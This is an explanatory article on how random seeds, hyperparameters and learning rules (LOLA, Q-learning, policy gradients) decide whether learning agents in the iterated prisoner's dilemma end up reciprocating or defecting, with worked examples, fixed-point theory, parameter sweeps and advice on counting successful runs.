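# How random seeds and hyperparameters affect whether learning agents come to reciprocate in social dilemmas

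## The game, the learners and what counts as a successful run

In a social dilemma, each participant gains by acting selfishly, whatever the others do, but everyone would be better off if nobody did. Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning study these dilemmas by having programs, called agents, play a simple game against each other many times. The agents start with more or less arbitrary behaviour and adjust it by trial and error to raise their own reward. Some pairs learn to reciprocate, with each agent cooperating if the other does and defecting otherwise, while other pairs end up in mutual defection.

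Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, trained pairs of agents with LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness) and repeated the training with ten random seeds. A run is one complete training, and its random seed is the number that fixes every random draw in it. The LOLA agents sometimes learned to reciprocate and often learned to always defect, even though the payoffs, network and learning rates were the same in every run. This raises the questions of why a random seed should determine whether agents learn to reciprocate, and how much anyone can conclude when an algorithm cooperated in the handful of runs its designers tried.

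### The iterated prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced LOLA with the payoffs below, which several later studies kept. Player 1's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
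| **Player 1 cooperates** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

A player who switches from cooperating to defecting gains one point, whatever the other player does, and the other player loses two. So in a single round both players defect and get −2 each, although they would have got −1 each if both had cooperated.

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma (IPD), the same two players play repeatedly and can react to earlier moves. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, determines how much later rounds matter. A reward t rounds from now is multiplied by γ^t. One can read γ as patience or as the probability that the game continues after each round. Foerster and colleagues set γ to 0.96, which on the second reading means that the game has a 4% chance of ending after each round and lasts 25 rounds on average. They multiply the discounted total by 1 − γ to get a payoff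 per round, which is −1 for lasting mutual cooperation and −2 for lasting mutual defection.

The discount factor γ determines whether cooperating can be the better strategy. Against an opponent who cooperates until someone defects and then defects forever, a player who keeps cooperating gets −1 every round, while one who defects gets 0 once and −2 in every later round. Defecting is better only if γ is below 1/2. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process*, gives the general threshold as (T − R)/(T − P), where T is the payoff for defecting on a cooperator, R the payoff for mutual cooperation and P the payoff for mutual defection. He points out that an experimenter who finds defection at γ = 0.4 and cooperation at γ = 0.6 has measured this threshold and learned little about the algorithm. At γ = 0.96 the game is far above the threshold, so if two learners still end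 up defecting, impatience is not the reason.

### Strategies with one step of memory

An agent with one step of memory sees only the previous round. Five probabilities of cooperating describe its behaviour completely: one for the opening round, and one for after each of the outcomes CC, CD, DC and DD, with the agent's own move written first. Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, write the classic strategies as the last four of these probabilities. The table adds the opening move and the payoffs per round, calculated from LOLA's payoffs at γ = 0.96.

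| Strategy | Start | CC | CD | DC | DD | Payoff against a copy | Payoff against always-defect | What the defector gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2.04 | −1.92 |
| Pavlov | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2.51 | −0.98 |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2.04 | −1.92 |
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −3 | 0 |
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

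Tit-for-tat copies the other player's last move. Pavlov, also called win-stay, lose-shift, cooperates after both players made the same move and defects otherwise. Grim trigger cooperates until either player defects, then always defects. Learning agents usually end near one of these strategies, with probabilities of cooperating such as 0.95 or 0.1 instead of 1 or 0.

Four of the five strategies score −1 against a copy of themselves. If two agents cooperate in every round, they could therefore be playing tit-for-tat, Pavlov, grim trigger or unconditional cooperation, which differ only in how they respond to a defection. The difference matters because a self-interested partner has no reason to cooperate with an unconditional cooperator. In the table, the defector scores 0 against unconditional cooperation but −1.92 against tit-for-tat. Zhao and colleagues therefore paired their trained agents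 with a fixed program that always defects and checked that the agents stopped cooperating.

An agent that cooperates with a copy of itself may still exploit other learners, so testing it only against copies can make it look like a reciprocator. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent, DUOS, that keeps changing its policy while it plays. Two copies of DUOS cooperated in 99.8% of their final rounds. Against an ordinary learner, DUOS ended up cooperating in 16.4% of rounds while its partner cooperated in 92.9%.

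With LOLA's payoffs, a permanent defector gets −0.98 against a Pavlov player, slightly more than the −1 it would get by cooperating. In *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023) give γ > (T − R)/(R − P) as a condition under which Pavlov can sustain itself. The right-hand side equals 1 for LOLA's payoffs, so no discount factor meets the condition. A study that finds Pavlov under other payoffs has therefore found a strategy that this game does not support. Baek and colleagues note that a single mistaken defection sends two grim-trigger players into lasting defection, and agents that explore make such mistakes constantly.

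### Learning as if the other agent stood still

An independent learner improves its own reward and treats the other agent as a fixed part of the environment. Most work on the iterated prisoner's dilemma (IPD) uses two families of methods.

Q-learning keeps a table with one entry Q(s, a) for each situation s (the last round's outcome) and each action a. The entry estimates the discounted reward that follows from taking that action there. After each round the agent corrects the entry it has just used:

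Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward the agent received, s′ is the new situation, and α is the learning rate, which sets how far one experience moves the estimate. Suppose the opponent is cooperating and every entry starts at −25, the discounted value of cooperating forever at γ = 0.96. With α = 0.1, defecting once brings a reward of 0 and raises the entry for defection to −24.9, while cooperating once brings −1 and leaves the entry for cooperation at −25. Defection therefore has the higher estimate as soon as the agent tries it. Its entry falls again only after the agent learns from further play that the situations following a defection are worth less.

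A Q-learner usually takes the action with the higher entry but sometimes explores by taking the other. The exploration rate ε sets how often it explores, but authors define ε differently. In Bertrand and colleagues' study, the agent takes the lower-valued action with probability ε. In *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (Meylahn and Schäfer, 2026), the agent chooses at random with probability ε, so it takes the lower-valued action with probability ε/2. An ε of 0.1 therefore means a 10% chance of taking the lower-valued action in the first study and a 5% chance in the second.

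Policy-gradient methods skip the table of values and adjust the behaviour directly. In the simplest case the agent's parameters θ are five real numbers, and a logistic function turns each into a cooperation probability. Two such policies generate a Markov chain over the four outcomes, so agent 1's expected discounted reward has a closed formula, V₁ = p₀ᵀ(I − γM)⁻¹r₁. In it p₀ holds the probabilities of the four outcomes in the opening round, M the probabilities of moving from each outcome to the next, and r₁ agent 1's payoffs. The agent then takes a small step uphill,

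θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁(θ₁, θ₂),

where δ is the learning rate and ∇₁ the gradient with respect to θ₁ alone. When no closed formula exists, the agent plays a batch of games (4,000 at a time in Foerster and colleagues' experiments) and makes each action more likely in proportion to how far the reward that followed exceeded a baseline.

In both families, agent 1 computes its improvement as if θ₂ were fixed. This assumption holds only if the opponent has stopped learning, so it is wrong during training. It also favours defection early on, because a partner that acts almost randomly hardly reacts to anything, and agent 1 can gain a point per round by defecting while losing almost nothing. Foerster and colleagues found that randomly initialised independent learners end in defection with high probability.

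### Learning with the other agent's next step in view

LOLA's only change is that the agent evaluates its policy against the opponent as it will be after the opponent's next learning step. OpenAI's *Learning to model other minds* (2017) explains the idea with two agents, Alice and Bob. Alice works out how Bob's next learning step depends on her policy and how that step will affect her reward, then adjusts her policy so that the step turns out better for her.

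Write L for the loss, which is the expected discounted reward with its sign reversed. An independent learner minimises L₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent minimises

L₁(θ₁, θ₂ − η∇₂L₂(θ₁, θ₂)).

The second argument is agent 2's policy after one independent learning step of size η. The number η is the look-ahead rate, the learning rate that agent 1 assumes its opponent uses; at η = 0 the formula describes an independent learner again. Since agent 2's step depends on θ₁, agent 1 differentiates through it, and with θ₂′ for the updated parameters its gradient has two parts:

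∇₁L₁(θ₁, θ₂′) − η [∇₁∇₂L₂(θ₁, θ₂)] ∇₂L₁(θ₁, θ₂′).

The term before the minus sign is the ordinary update, which moves agent 1 towards a better reply. The rest multiplies how much agent 1 can change agent 2's update by how much agent 1's payoff depends on agent 2's resulting policy.

The payoffs show why the extra term can favour reciprocity. Agent 2 loses one point now by cooperating. If agent 1 is more likely to cooperate after agent 2 has cooperated than after it has defected, by a margin m, agent 2 recovers 2γm points in the next round. Once m exceeds 1/(2γ), about 0.52 at γ = 0.96, agent 2 gains more than it loses by cooperating, so its own gradient favours cooperation. Agent 1 gains two points each time agent 2 cooperates, so it has a reason to increase the margin. It is not guaranteed to reach the threshold, however, and LOLA's results across settings are mixed.

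Two versions of the rule are in use. Foerster and colleagues approximated the objective to first order around the opponent's current parameters. Zhao and colleagues instead differentiated the expression above directly and found that this generally gave better and more consistent results. Both versions assume that the opponent learns independently, which is false whenever two LOLA agents train together.

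### What the seed decides and what the experimenter decides

In Meylahn and Schäfer's model, the starting entries of the Q-tables, the first situation and the exploratory actions are random. The experimenter sets the four payoffs and three hyperparameters (values chosen before training): the discount factor, the exploration rate and the learning rate. In larger studies, the experimenter also chooses the network architecture. These choices can matter as much as any seed. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) reports that differences in learning rates alone can determine whether a population of gradient learners ends in unconditional defection or stable cooperation.

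What the seed controls depends on the set-up. Two agents that follow exact gradients in the IPD never sample an action, so the seed can change only their starting parameters. When agents sample their actions, the seed also affects their moves. Larger games add random events of their own. In the Coin Game, two players collect coins on a small grid, and a player loses two points when the other takes its coin. In Lee and colleagues' version, each collected coin reappears on a random cell. A difference between seeds there could therefore come from the starting parameters, the sampled moves or the coin placement.

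Initialisation, the values or weights from which learning starts, can be a hyperparameter, but it can also depend on the seed. Bertrand and colleagues observe that the user sets the starting entries of a Q-table by hand, while in a neural network the starting Q-values result from random weights. The experimenter chooses the distribution of those weights, and the seed determines the draw. Different draws can affect learning even when the starting behaviour is the same. Zhao and colleagues built two networks with the same architecture and cooperation probabilities but different weights, and a single LOLA update produced very different policies from them.

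### Counting successes

The success rate is the share of runs that meet a stated test for reciprocity or cooperation, so it depends heavily on the test. Zhao and colleagues counted a run as having found tit-for-tat if the agents earned more than 80% of the best joint reward and both cooperated with probability below 0.65 after the opponent had defected. On LOLA's payoff scale, this reward threshold is −1.2 per round. They call the thresholds somewhat arbitrary and also publish the underlying probabilities. The 0.65 threshold looks lenient, because an agent that always cooperates after cooperation and cooperates 60% of the time after defection would pass. Its probability of cooperating drops by only 0.4 when its partner defects, so a self-interested partner would do better to defect.

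A success rate also requires each run to settle on an outcome. Meylahn and Schäfer's agents never stop exploring, and they drift indefinitely between cooperative and defecting strategies, so the researchers measure the fraction of time a pair spends in each.

When runs do settle, each either succeeds or fails, and the share that succeed is an estimate of the success rate over unlimited runs with new seeds. If 3 of 5 runs succeed, the exact 95% binomial interval for that rate extends from about 15% to 95%. The lower end is the true rate at which 3 or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which 3 or fewer would. The algorithm may therefore reciprocate in few runs or in nearly all of them.

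A perfect score in a few runs is weak evidence that an algorithm is reliable. Five successes in 5 runs are compatible with any true success rate from about 48% up, because an algorithm that succeeds 48% of the time would still have a perfect score in one of every forty sets of 5 runs. With 20 successes in 20 runs, the lower end rises to 83%. Scores of 5 out of 5 for one method and 3 out of 5 for another also don't show that the methods differ. If eight successes were distributed at random among ten runs, five for each method, the probability that one method would get five and the other three is 4 in 9.

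The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and that nobody chose the seeds or tuned the settings by looking at the same runs. It covers only the settings used, so a narrow interval at one learning rate does not apply to another. It also requires the number of successful runs, because an average payoff of −1.5 can come from ten runs that each score about −1.5, or from five pairs that cooperate and five that defect.

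## Theory: why the same learning rule can end in cooperation or defection

Two agents that use the same learning rule keep changing their strategies until they reach a fixed point, which is a pair of strategies that the rule leaves unchanged. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma (IPD), there are usually several fixed points, some cooperative and some not. Each has a basin of attraction, which is the set of starting strategies from which learning ends at that point.

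If nothing in training is random, the starting point alone determines the outcome. If the agents explore or sample their moves, a pair can also move from one basin to another by chance. The success rate then depends on how the starting points are distributed across the basins and how often pairs cross between them.

### Which strategies are fixed points

An agent that remembers one round and never randomises has 16 possible strategies, because it either cooperates or defects after each of the four outcomes. In *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, Usui and Ueda (2021) supposed for each strategy that both players used it, solved for the resulting Q-values, and checked whether the strategy picks the higher-valued action after every outcome. Apart from special cases at exact parameter values, only always-defect, grim trigger and Pavlov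 pass this check. Always-defect passes at every discount factor, so making the agents more patient never removes it. The other two pass only above the thresholds given earlier.

Tit-for-tat fails because the test includes outcomes that two tit-for-tat players reach only by accident. If one of them defects by mistake, the two then take turns defecting. With LOLA's payoffs, each alternates between 0 and −3, an average of about −1.5 per round. A player who forgives a single defection brings both back to mutual cooperation, where each gets −1. Tit-for-tat is therefore not the best response to itself after a defection, and a Q-learner that explores enough will learn this.

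The list is longer if players may randomise. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* reports four types of symmetric equilibrium among players who remember only the previous round: both cooperate, both defect, they alternate, or they use equalizer strategies, which fix the opponent's payoff whatever the opponent does.

### The route from always-defect to Pavlov

An experimenter who knows the fixed points still cannot predict which one a learner will reach. Bertrand and colleagues proved a result about which one Q-learning reaches. In their model, both players act from one shared Q-table, and each sees the last round from its own perspective. The theorems therefore describe a learner playing against itself, not two independent learners with separate tables.

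The table has eight entries. Write Q(DD, C) for the estimated value of cooperating after mutual defection, and so on. Learning starts after a round of mutual defection, with defection ahead of cooperation in every situation. R and P are again the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Assumption 3.1 then sets these conditions on the starting values:

- P/(1 − γ) < Q(DD, C)
- Q(DD, C) < L < Q(CC, C), and Q(DD, D) < Q(CC, C), where L = R/(1 − γ) − (R − P)/(1 − γ²)
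- Q(CC, C) < R/(1 − γ)

The outer limits are the values of defecting forever and of cooperating forever. L is the value of defecting after mutual cooperation when the pair alternates between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. The conditions require the learner to start out optimistic about cooperating, within limits. Its initial estimate for cooperating after mutual defection (DD) must be higher than lasting defection would justify.

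Theorem 3.2 covers a learner that never explores. From any start that meets the conditions, it leaves always-defect and learns Pavlov.

Theorem 3.3 covers learners that explore, at a rate ε small enough for Pavlov to remain a fixed point. If the learning rate α is at most C·log(1/ε)/log(1/δ), where C is a constant and δ is the acceptable probability of failure, then with probability 1 − δ the learner reaches a cooperative policy in a number of rounds proportional to 1/α. A cooperative policy here is either Pavlov or lose-shift, which cooperates only after mutual defection. Two lose-shift players cooperate only every other round, so this guarantee is weaker than the one without exploration.

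### A worked example

Bertrand and colleagues' experiments use a payoff of 3.6 for mutual cooperation, 2 for mutual defection, 3.8 for defecting against a cooperator and 1.8 for cooperating with a defector. The discount factor is 0.6. Defecting forever is then worth 2/0.4 = 5, cooperating forever is worth 3.6/0.4 = 9, and L is 9 − 1.6/0.64 = 6.5. The main conditions become

5 < Q(DD, C) < 6.5 < Q(CC, C) < 9.

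With a learning rate of 0.1, no exploration, and starting values of Q(DD, C) = 5.1, Q(DD, D) = 6, Q(CC, C) = 7 and Q(CC, D) = 8, the Q-learning update produces the following round-by-round path.

| Rounds | What both players do | What happens to the estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 1–57 | Defect | Q(DD, D) falls from 6 to just under 5.1 |
| 58–69 | Cooperate and defect in turn | Q(DD, C) rises from 5.1 to 6.5, and Q(CC, D) falls from 8 to 6.9 |
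| 70 onwards | Cooperate | Q(CC, C) rises from 7 towards 9 |

At first the players only defect, so only the estimate for defecting after DD changes. It falls towards 5, its true value if both players keep defecting. Once it drops below 5.1, the unchanged estimate for cooperating, both players switch to cooperating after DD.

This makes the strategy lose-shift. The players now alternate between cooperating and defecting, because defection still has the higher estimate after CC. Each defection after CC loses them a round of mutual cooperation, so the estimate for defecting there keeps falling until it is below 7. The players then cooperate after CC as well, and the strategy is Pavlov. Cooperation lasts because its estimate rises with every further round.

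If Q(DD, C) starts at 4.9 instead of 5.1 and nothing else changes, the estimate for defecting still falls towards 5 but never reaches 4.9, so the players defect forever. This 4% change in one of the eight starting values moves the start into another basin. If Q(DD, C) stays at 5.1 but Q(CC, C) starts at 6.2 instead of 7, the estimate for defecting after CC falls only to about 6.4, so the players alternate forever between mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

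The shared table matters because it makes both players switch to cooperating in the same round. Suppose each player had its own table, with Q(DD, C) at 5.1 for one and 5.2 for the other, and all estimates for defecting after a one-sided defection at 5. The player at 5.2 switches first and cooperates alone. It gets 1.8, which lowers its estimate for cooperating to 5.16, and it goes back to defecting. Its partner gets 3.8 for defecting, which raises the partner's estimate for defecting from about 5.2 to 5.36. Both are now less likely to cooperate than before. Bertrand and colleagues call the shared table the major limitation of their analysis and say that their proofs currently depend on it.

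### Policy gradients and the starting policy

Policy-gradient learners start from a policy instead of a table of estimates. With LOLA's payoffs, an agent gains by cooperating only if its partner's margin (how much likelier the partner is to cooperate after the agent cooperates than after it defects) exceeds the 0.52 derived earlier. Two agents that start close to random have margins near zero, and neither has any incentive to raise its own margin enough to make cooperation worthwhile for the other.

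Experimental results are consistent with the theory. Zhao and colleagues report that independent learners never find tit-for-tat when they start from policies close to random, but can find it when they start close enough to it. They do not say how close. In *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018) drew starting parameters from a normal distribution centred on a 50% chance of cooperating. Over 300 runs, their independent learners mostly ended in defection.

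The gradient weights each situation by how often it occurs. In Zhao and colleagues' averages over 20 runs, independent learners at the end of training cooperated with probability 0.00 after mutual defection, 0.07 after a one-sided defection and 0.19 after mutual cooperation. Mutual cooperation becomes rare as the agents learn to defect, so they never fully unlearn cooperating after it.

The same weighting helps to explain how gradient learners can settle near tit-for-tat although it is not a fixed point of Q-learning. Two agents that nearly always cooperate rarely see what follows a defection, so the gradient changes their response to it only slowly. Once the partner's margin exceeds 0.52, cooperating is the better choice after every outcome, even a defection by the partner. Each agent therefore slowly becomes more forgiving, which shrinks its own margin. If an agent's margin falls below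 0.52 before the two have almost stopped defecting, its partner's gradient turns back towards defection.

*Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) found a similar decay in a related game where agents can respond to what the opponent is about to do. Independent learners started with about a 95% chance of answering cooperation with cooperation and a 5% chance of answering defection with cooperation. Their initial cooperation began to break down after a few hundred learning steps. LOLA learners with the same starting probabilities were still cooperating after 1,000 steps. Both kinds of learner had become more forgiving. A policy that cooperates early in training may therefore lie outside the cooperative basin, which a short run would not reveal.

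The basins also depend on the learning rule. Letcher and colleagues compared LOLA with LookAhead, a variant that also anticipates the opponent's next step but omits the term for the agent's own influence on that step. With the same starting distribution, payoffs and learning rate, LOLA agents mostly learned tit-for-tat, while LookAhead agents mostly defected, so removing that term put most of the starting region into the basin of defection.

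### How noise moves learners between basins

In the worked example, a learner that started with Q(DD, C) at 4.9 defected forever because it never explored. If each player occasionally tries the other action, the low starting value delays cooperation but does not rule it out. A player that cooperates alone gets 1.8 and returns to mutual defection, for a total value of 1.8 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.8, which lowers its estimate. If both happen to cooperate in the same round, the total is 3.6 + 0.6 × 8 = 8.4. One such round raises the estimate from 4.9 to 5.25, above the boundary at 5, and the players can then learn Pavlov. At an exploration rate of 1%, both players explore in the same round about once in 10,000 rounds.

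Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, measured how much such chance events matter for two learners with separate tables. Their algorithm, Expected SARSA, differs from Q-learning only in that it values the next situation by the agent's average behaviour there, including exploration, instead of by the best action. The reward is 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. In one of their two games, the reward is 1.5 for defecting against a cooperator and −0.2 for cooperating with a defector.

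Barfuss and Meylahn first gave the learners perfect, noise-free information about the consequences of each action. At a learning rate of 1, each agent jumps straight to its best reply. They traced these jumps with a method that builds on Meylahn and Janssen's work on Q-learning with memory one. At most 1/64 of the space of starting values led to Pavlov, whatever the payoffs, discount factor and exploration rate. Smaller learning steps raised this share considerably, to as much as 40–50% of 250 random starts when the learning and exploration rates were below about 0.1.

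Then they let the agents learn from finite samples. The agents played a batch of 2,048 or 4,096 rounds, averaged their experiences and updated their estimates. The average from a finite batch is slightly off, and this error is the noise. Across 1,000 random starts, the share of pairs playing Pavlov rose to over 80%, about twice the best result without noise. In a wider check with batches of 1,000 to 10,000 rounds, the share came close to 100% for many combinations of settings.

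Barfuss and Meylahn hypothesize that Pavlov withstands noise better than the other two fixed points, always-defect and grim trigger, which would explain why noise moves more pairs into Pavlov than out of it. In their simulations, the shares of the other two first rose and then fell, while Pavlov's share kept growing. The reason may be how each strategy responds to a slip. After one player's slip, two Pavlov players both defect once and then both cooperate again. Two grim-trigger players return to cooperation only when both happen to cooperate in the same round, so they do much worse after a slip and have far fewer chances to learn that mutual cooperation is more rewarding. The study shows the pattern clearly but does not prove this explanation.

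Batch learners needed on the order of 100,000 rounds to reach high levels of cooperation, and learners that updated after every round needed about a million. Two studies of the same algorithm can therefore report different success rates simply because one ran for fewer rounds.

More exploration can also be worse, because it makes the partner less predictable. In Barfuss and Meylahn's formula for the game above, Pavlov is a fixed point without exploration if the discount factor exceeds 0.5. If agents choose at random in 10% of rounds, the threshold rises to about 0.60, and at 30% it rises to 0.93. Above roughly a third of rounds, no discount factor is high enough. The payoffs matter just as much. Pavlov is never a fixed point under LOLA's payoffs, so the 80% figure does not apply to them.

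With too little noise, an agent can instead stop at a strategy that is not a fixed point, because it never gathers the experience that would change it. Usui and Ueda trained a Q-learner against a fixed grim-trigger player. They set the discount factor to 0.2, below the 0.4 that their payoffs require for cooperation, so the best reply was to defect. The learner nevertheless kept cooperating after mutual cooperation. It could defect against a cooperating partner only once per game, because the partner defected forever afterwards, and one experience per game was too little to correct its value estimates. When the grim-trigger player made mistakes in 1% of its moves, the learner had more chances to try defecting, and it learned to defect.

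### Neural networks

These results concern agents with a few adjustable numbers. For neural networks, no theorem in this line of work gives the size of the basins. Bertrand and colleagues' proof follows one or two table entries at a time and relies on the others not changing. In a network, the same weights produce every estimate, so lowering the estimate for defecting after DD also shifts the estimate for cooperating, and the two may cross sooner, later or not at all.

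Bertrand and colleagues suggest getting around the problem by first training the network against a random opponent. Defection is always best against such an opponent, so the network starts from always-defect, but with high value estimates because the opponent cooperates half the time. With the payoffs of the worked example, a table trained this way would hold 7.25 for every defection and 7.05 for every cooperation. These values break Assumption 3.1, since 7.05 is above the limit of 6.5 on Q(DD, C), but the round-by-round calculation still ends in Pavlov, after only nine rounds. Even for tables, Assumption 3.1 is therefore sufficient but not necessary for reaching Pavlov.

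Bertrand and colleagues tried the method on a small network playing against itself, and the policy averaged over five runs reached Pavlov after about 6,000 iterations. All five runs began with the preliminary training, so they did not test networks that start from ordinary random weights.

More general convergence theorems are also not enough to predict whether agents will cooperate or defect. Letcher and colleagues proved that LookAhead converges to a stable fixed point if it starts close enough and takes small enough steps, but the theorem does not give the size of the region where this holds. It also does not apply to always-defect in the IPD, because a logistic function gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1 only at infinite parameter values. Agents can therefore approach always-defect but never reach a fixed point there.

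For policy networks, the effect of random initial weights depends on the starting behaviour they produce. Zhao and colleagues note that the usual ways of drawing weights produce policies close to random. Independent learners that start with such policies learn to defect, so a new seed is unlikely to change the result. Seeds can matter much more when the starting values fall on both sides of the boundary between learning to cooperate and learning to defect, as they did for Barfuss and Meylahn's learners. With LOLA, networks that start with the same behaviour can still learn differently, because the update also depends on how each network represents its policy.

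The remaining option is to estimate how often training ends in cooperation by drawing many sets of initial weights, training each to the end and counting the outcomes. If 45% of 250 starts end in cooperation, the 95% margin of error is about six percentage points either way.

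## Parameter sweeps with independent learners

In a parameter sweep, researchers train agents repeatedly at each of many settings and count the runs that end in cooperation. Sweeps cover cases that the theorems don't, such as two learners that each have their own table.

### Learning rate and exploration with a shared table

Bertrand and colleagues varied the learning rate α and the exploration rate ε in the game from the worked example above, where mutual cooperation pays 3.6 and defecting against a cooperator pays 3.8. At each pair of values, they trained their shared-table learner 100 times, for 2,000 rounds each, from optimistic starting values. Smaller values of α and ε made cooperation more likely, as their theorem predicts. At ε = 0.2 they found no cooperation, though zero successes in 100 runs are compatible with a true success rate of up to 3.6%.

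They attribute the failure at ε = 0.2 to Pavlov no longer being a fixed point, but a calculation with their payoffs points to a different cause, because Pavlov remains a fixed point until about ε = 0.26. Two Pavlov players cooperate only after matching moves, so a round that follows matching moves is worth 1.6 − 3.6ε points more than one that follows different moves, or 0.88 points more at ε = 0.2. After mutual cooperation, cooperating again instead of defecting raises the probability of matching moves by 1 − 2ε, or 0.6. With the discount factor of 0.6, this increase is worth 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.88, or about 0.32 points, while defecting gains only 0.2 points immediately.

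Noise is a more likely cause. At ε = 0.2 and α = 0.1, the partner's exploratory moves typically shift the estimate for cooperating up or down by about 0.2, but the true values of cooperating and defecting differ by only 0.12. The learner will therefore often rank them in the wrong order. At ε = 0.01, the typical fluctuation is 0.06 and the difference is 0.72, so such mistakes are rare. A smaller α also reduces the fluctuation, because each estimate averages over more rounds.

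Exploration can also cancel the effect of an optimistic start. In the worked example, the players begin to cooperate once their estimate for defecting falls below 5.1. If each player cooperates by accident in 1% of rounds, defecting is worth slightly more than before, and the estimate falls towards 5.05. At 20%, the estimate approaches 5.9, so it never falls below 5.1.

Bertrand and colleagues did not run a similar sweep for neural networks, so the study has no success rates for them comparable to those for tabular Q-learning. Their five deep Q-learning runs all used one setting, with a discount factor of 0.8 and exploration that fell from 50% to 1%. Each run took three hours on a graphics processor, so 100 runs at a single setting would have taken 300 hours.

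### Two learners with separate tables

In *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Schaefer (2023) simulated two Q-learners with separate Q-tables, varying both the game and the learners' settings. The learning and exploration rates each ranged from 0.01 to 0.10 in steps of 0.01, and both learners always had the same settings. Schaefer rescaled the payoffs to 1 for defecting against a cooperator and 0 for mutual defection. Two parameters then describe the game: r, the payoff for mutual cooperation, and s, the loss from cooperating with a defector. Varying r, s, the discount factor and the two rates produced 150,000 combinations. Schaefer simulated 100 games of a million rounds each for every combination.

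On this scale, LOLA's payoffs correspond to r = 0.5 and s = 0.5. This value of r is just below the grid's range of 0.525 to 0.975.

Schaefer classified each pair by the strategies in its tables after the last round. A pair counts as cooperative if it meets two conditions:

- The players do not stay in mutual defection once they reach it.
- Whatever the starting situation, neither player ends up cooperating with a defector more than half the time.

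Most pairs that pass are two Pavlov players, two unconditional cooperators, or two players who alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Two grim-trigger players fail because they never return to cooperation after a defection.

This definition differs from reciprocity because it excludes grim trigger, which punishes defection, and includes unconditional cooperation, which does not. Schaefer chose it because it requires pairs to recover from a single defection, but found no similarly clear pattern when unforgiving strategies counted as cooperative, so the pattern below concerns forgiving cooperation.

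### The frontier between cooperation and defection

Schaefer's main result is a formula for the boundary between games in which the learners mostly defect and games in which they start to cooperate. Suppose that a player must choose between grim trigger and always defecting, and that the partner makes the same choice. Let p be the lowest probability of the partner choosing grim trigger at which grim trigger is worth choosing. With discount factor γ,

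p = (1 − γ)s / [r − (1 − γ)(1 − s)].

A high p means that cooperating is risky. Schaefer combined this idea with a model from evolutionary game theory, which measures how strongly a population moves towards cooperation and towards defection. For this game, the ratio of the two forces simplifies to the left-hand side below, and cooperation begins to appear where

(1 − p)³(1 + p) / [p³(2 − p)] = [γ/(1 − γ)] · K(α) · ε.

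Schaefer fitted the factor K(α) to the simulations rather than deriving it from theory, and found values of about 31 at α = 0.01 and about 1,430 at α = 0.1. Since the right-hand side grows with both α and ε, faster learning and more exploration restrict cooperation to less risky games.

With r = 0.775 and γ = 0.9, the formula predicts cooperation when s is below about 4.6 if α and ε are both 0.01, but only when s is below about 0.5 if both are 0.1. The fit is rough, and its typical error turns these limits into ranges of about 3 to 7 and 0.3 to 0.8. Even with that error, the formula predicts that agents in a game with s = 2 will cooperate at the lower settings and defect at the higher ones. An experimenter who tried only one of these settings could conclude either that Q-learners cooperate in this game or that they defect, depending on the setting.

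The boundary is sharp only in games where the players' patience or the reward for mutual cooperation is well above the minimum that grim trigger requires. Closer to that minimum, the share of cooperative pairs rises gradually, and some pairs reach high cooperation rates before the predicted boundary. Schaefer attributes this early cooperation to low learning rates. Elsewhere, α and ε moved the boundary but had no systematic effect on its steepness.

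The kind of cooperation also changes across the grid. Pavlov pairs appear near the boundary, but unconditional cooperators tend to replace them in the games most favourable to cooperation. Some of the highest success rates therefore come from pairs that would not punish a defector. Each player in such a pair could gain by defecting, and Schaefer's classification records the strategies at one moment while the agents are still learning, so these strategies may still change.

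### Why optimistic starting values mattered less

Schaefer's main simulations started every entry at the value of cooperating forever, and a second set started them all at 0, the value of defecting forever. The boundary formula remained accurate in the second set, although cooperation rates were lower throughout and rose less steeply at the boundary. Bertrand and colleagues' theorem assumes optimistic starting values. The results are compatible because the theorem gives a sufficient condition for a different design from Schaefer's.

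| | Bertrand and colleagues | Schaefer |
|---|---|---|
| Q-tables | One, which both players share | One for each player |
| Starting values | Optimistic | Optimistic, then pessimistic |
| Rounds per run | 2,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Runs per setting | 100 | 100 |
| Chance of taking the lower-valued action at ε = 0.01 | 1% | 0.5% |
| Expected rounds in which both players do so | 0.2 | 25 |

Players with a shared table switch to cooperation together, as in the worked example, but players with separate tables need rounds in which both happen to cooperate. Constant exploration produces such rounds if the run is long enough. At ε = 0.01, they are unlikely in 2,000 rounds but happen about 25 times in a million (last row of the table). At ε = 0.1, Schaefer's learners both take the lower-valued action about 2,500 times, so pessimistic learners get many chances to discover that mutual cooperation is worthwhile.

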